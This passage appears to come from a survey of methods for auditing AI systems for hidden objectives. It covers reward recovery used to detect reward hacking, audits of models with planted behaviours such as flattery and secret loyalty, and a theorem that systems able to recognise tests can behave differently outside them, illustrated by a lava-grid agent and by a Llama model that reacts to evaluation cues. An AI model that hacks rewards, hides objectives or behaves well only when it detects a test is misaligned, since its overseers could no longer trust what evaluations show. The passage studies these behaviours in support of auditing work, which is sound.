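Bou and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to retrain the original model. The reward from the first round led it to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. Retraining is a harder test of a recovered reward than classifying text, because training tends to exploit any mistake in a reward function.

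A narrow distribution can still favour the wrong functions. It shows that the data support a small set of the functions the method considers, all of which are weighted sums of the same features. The distribution tends to narrow as pairs accumulate, even if the true function is not a weighted sum of these features. Bou and colleagues found that five rounds gave a far narrower distribution than a single round, but similar accuracy.

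Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the same kind of comparison to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Write π₀ for the policy before training and π_E for the policy afterwards. If training maximised reward while penalising departures from π₀, then for a prompt x and an answer τ,

R(x, τ) = β·log( π_E(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x) ) + c(x)

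where β is the strength of the penalty and c(x) depends only on the prompt. Answers that became more common must have earned more reward. To estimate R, a program learns a score that picks out the trained model's answer from among several by the original.

Suppose a mouse went right half the time before training and goes right 80 per cent of the time afterwards. With β = 1, going right must have earned log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) = 1.39 more reward than going left. But if the mouse already headed for the cheese 80 per cent of the time and training changed nothing, the method returns the same reward for every move, because it recovers only what training added and not any objective the model already had.

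The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on them were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with win rates within two percentage points of 50 per cent. Beigi and colleagues then split each reward into contributions from many features, and flagged those that were unusually large on known examples of hacking. This identified hacked answers with a precision above 90 per cent in three cases: a deliberately flawed reward, a bias towards long answers and excessive refusals. The method needs examples of the problem, so it is better suited to tracing a known fault than to discovering an unknown objective.

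Beigi and colleagues accept that several reward functions can produce the same policy, but argue that an auditor needs only one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for repairing a model, but less so for predicting what it will do in new situations, where rewards that fitted equally well may imply different behaviour. All these methods also assume that training made the model better at earning its reward, so by the no-free-lunch theorem they can't rule out a model that minimises the opposite reward.

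### Searching for planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when users would not want that behaviour. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, as auditors of a real model would have to.

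Three of the four teams found the model's objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and did not find the objective. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, which included documents directly relevant to the objective. Because only one team had restricted access, luck or skill may also have played a part.

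In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons on a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. These versions rarely admitted to the behaviour when asked. The auditor questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each version with each set of tools.

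| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words are already fixed | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another model wrote a large, varied set of prompts. When the auditor wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The tools also differed in what they helped the auditor find. With Petri's records, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using chat alone.

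The tools' success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted a behaviour. In one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits. The tools helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Learning from examples is probably closer to ordinary training, which mostly shows or rewards behaviour instead of describing it.

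A test that allows ten guesses is lenient, and its success rate doesn't show how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Identifying a behaviour also doesn't establish the objective behind it. A model may flatter people out of habit or to gain their approval, and an auditor who reports "flattery" has not found out which. The teams in Marks and colleagues' study had the harder task of finding a single objective behind many different behaviours.

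### Tests that a system can recognise

An audit that finds no unstated goal doesn't prove that the system has none. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this point for systems that can pick up clues about whether they are being tested.

The theorem applies when testers observe the system in a finite set of situations, its behaviour may depend on such clues, and two candidate objectives would produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test limited to those situations can tell the two objectives apart. In the proof, the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of everything the testers and the system do. These probabilities are the same under both objectives, so each possible record is as likely under one objective as under the other, and no analysis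 of the records can distinguish them.

Suppose one mouse always goes to the cheese, and another goes to it only when the lights are on. An experimenter who always works with the lights on will collect the same data from both, however many trials they run.

The conclusion follows quickly because it is almost the same as the third assumption. It would hold even for a system with no clue that anyone was testing it, if its unusual behaviour fell outside the tested situations. Clues matter because they stop the usual remedy of more testing from working. Visiting at random times would soon reveal the second mouse's unusual behaviour, since some visits would happen in the dark, but more visits don't help if the experimenter's arrival always switches on the lights.

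Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use:

V ≤ √(2·I)

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any action between tests and ordinary use, and I is the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test. The formula assumes that tests and ordinary use are equally likely. If the observations allow a correct guess 60 per cent of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. An action that never happens in tests could then happen at most a fifth of the time in ordinary use. If the observations carry no information about testing, I is zero and the probabilities must be equal. Making tests resemble ordinary use therefore lowers the limit on V, even if the resemblance is imperfect.

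A simulation illustrates the theorem with agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always marked the lava in the tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a dangerous shortcut when there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In ordinary use, the rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent. A handful of tests without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but only a tester who suspected that guardrails mattered would have thought to remove them.

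Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated the effect in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. The model chose one label when the prompt indicated that an evaluation was under way and another when it indicated that the model was in use. It always gave the intended label with the original wording, but only 15.9 per cent of the time with paraphrases. It had learned to respond to particular phrases more than to the idea of a test. The example shows that a language model can have such a policy, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good test results imply deception, and regards tests as useful evidence about the situations they cover.

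### What access to internals adds

The theorem applies to records of behaviour. If the record also includes the system's activations, two objectives that lead to the same actions can be told apart whenever they produce different activations in some tested situation. For instance, neurons that responded to the laboratory lights would identify the second mouse while it was still heading for the cheese.

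The experimenter would still have to work out what the difference meant, because a mouse may notice the lights without letting them affect its choice. Recordings from a finite set of tests also have the original weakness, since two systems could have the same activations in all of those tests and differ in other situations. The full weights determine what a system would do in every situation, but nobody can check them all.

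Current tools for reading or altering activations helped Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor modestly at best. On one group of models trained on documents, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding models trained on example conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. One tool, which altered activations to make a model more honest, lowered the success rate across all the models from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

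The auditor was partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence in separate tests often did not improve the audits. The auditor used them too little, could not separate useful results from noise, or obtained the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one might get more out of the same tools.
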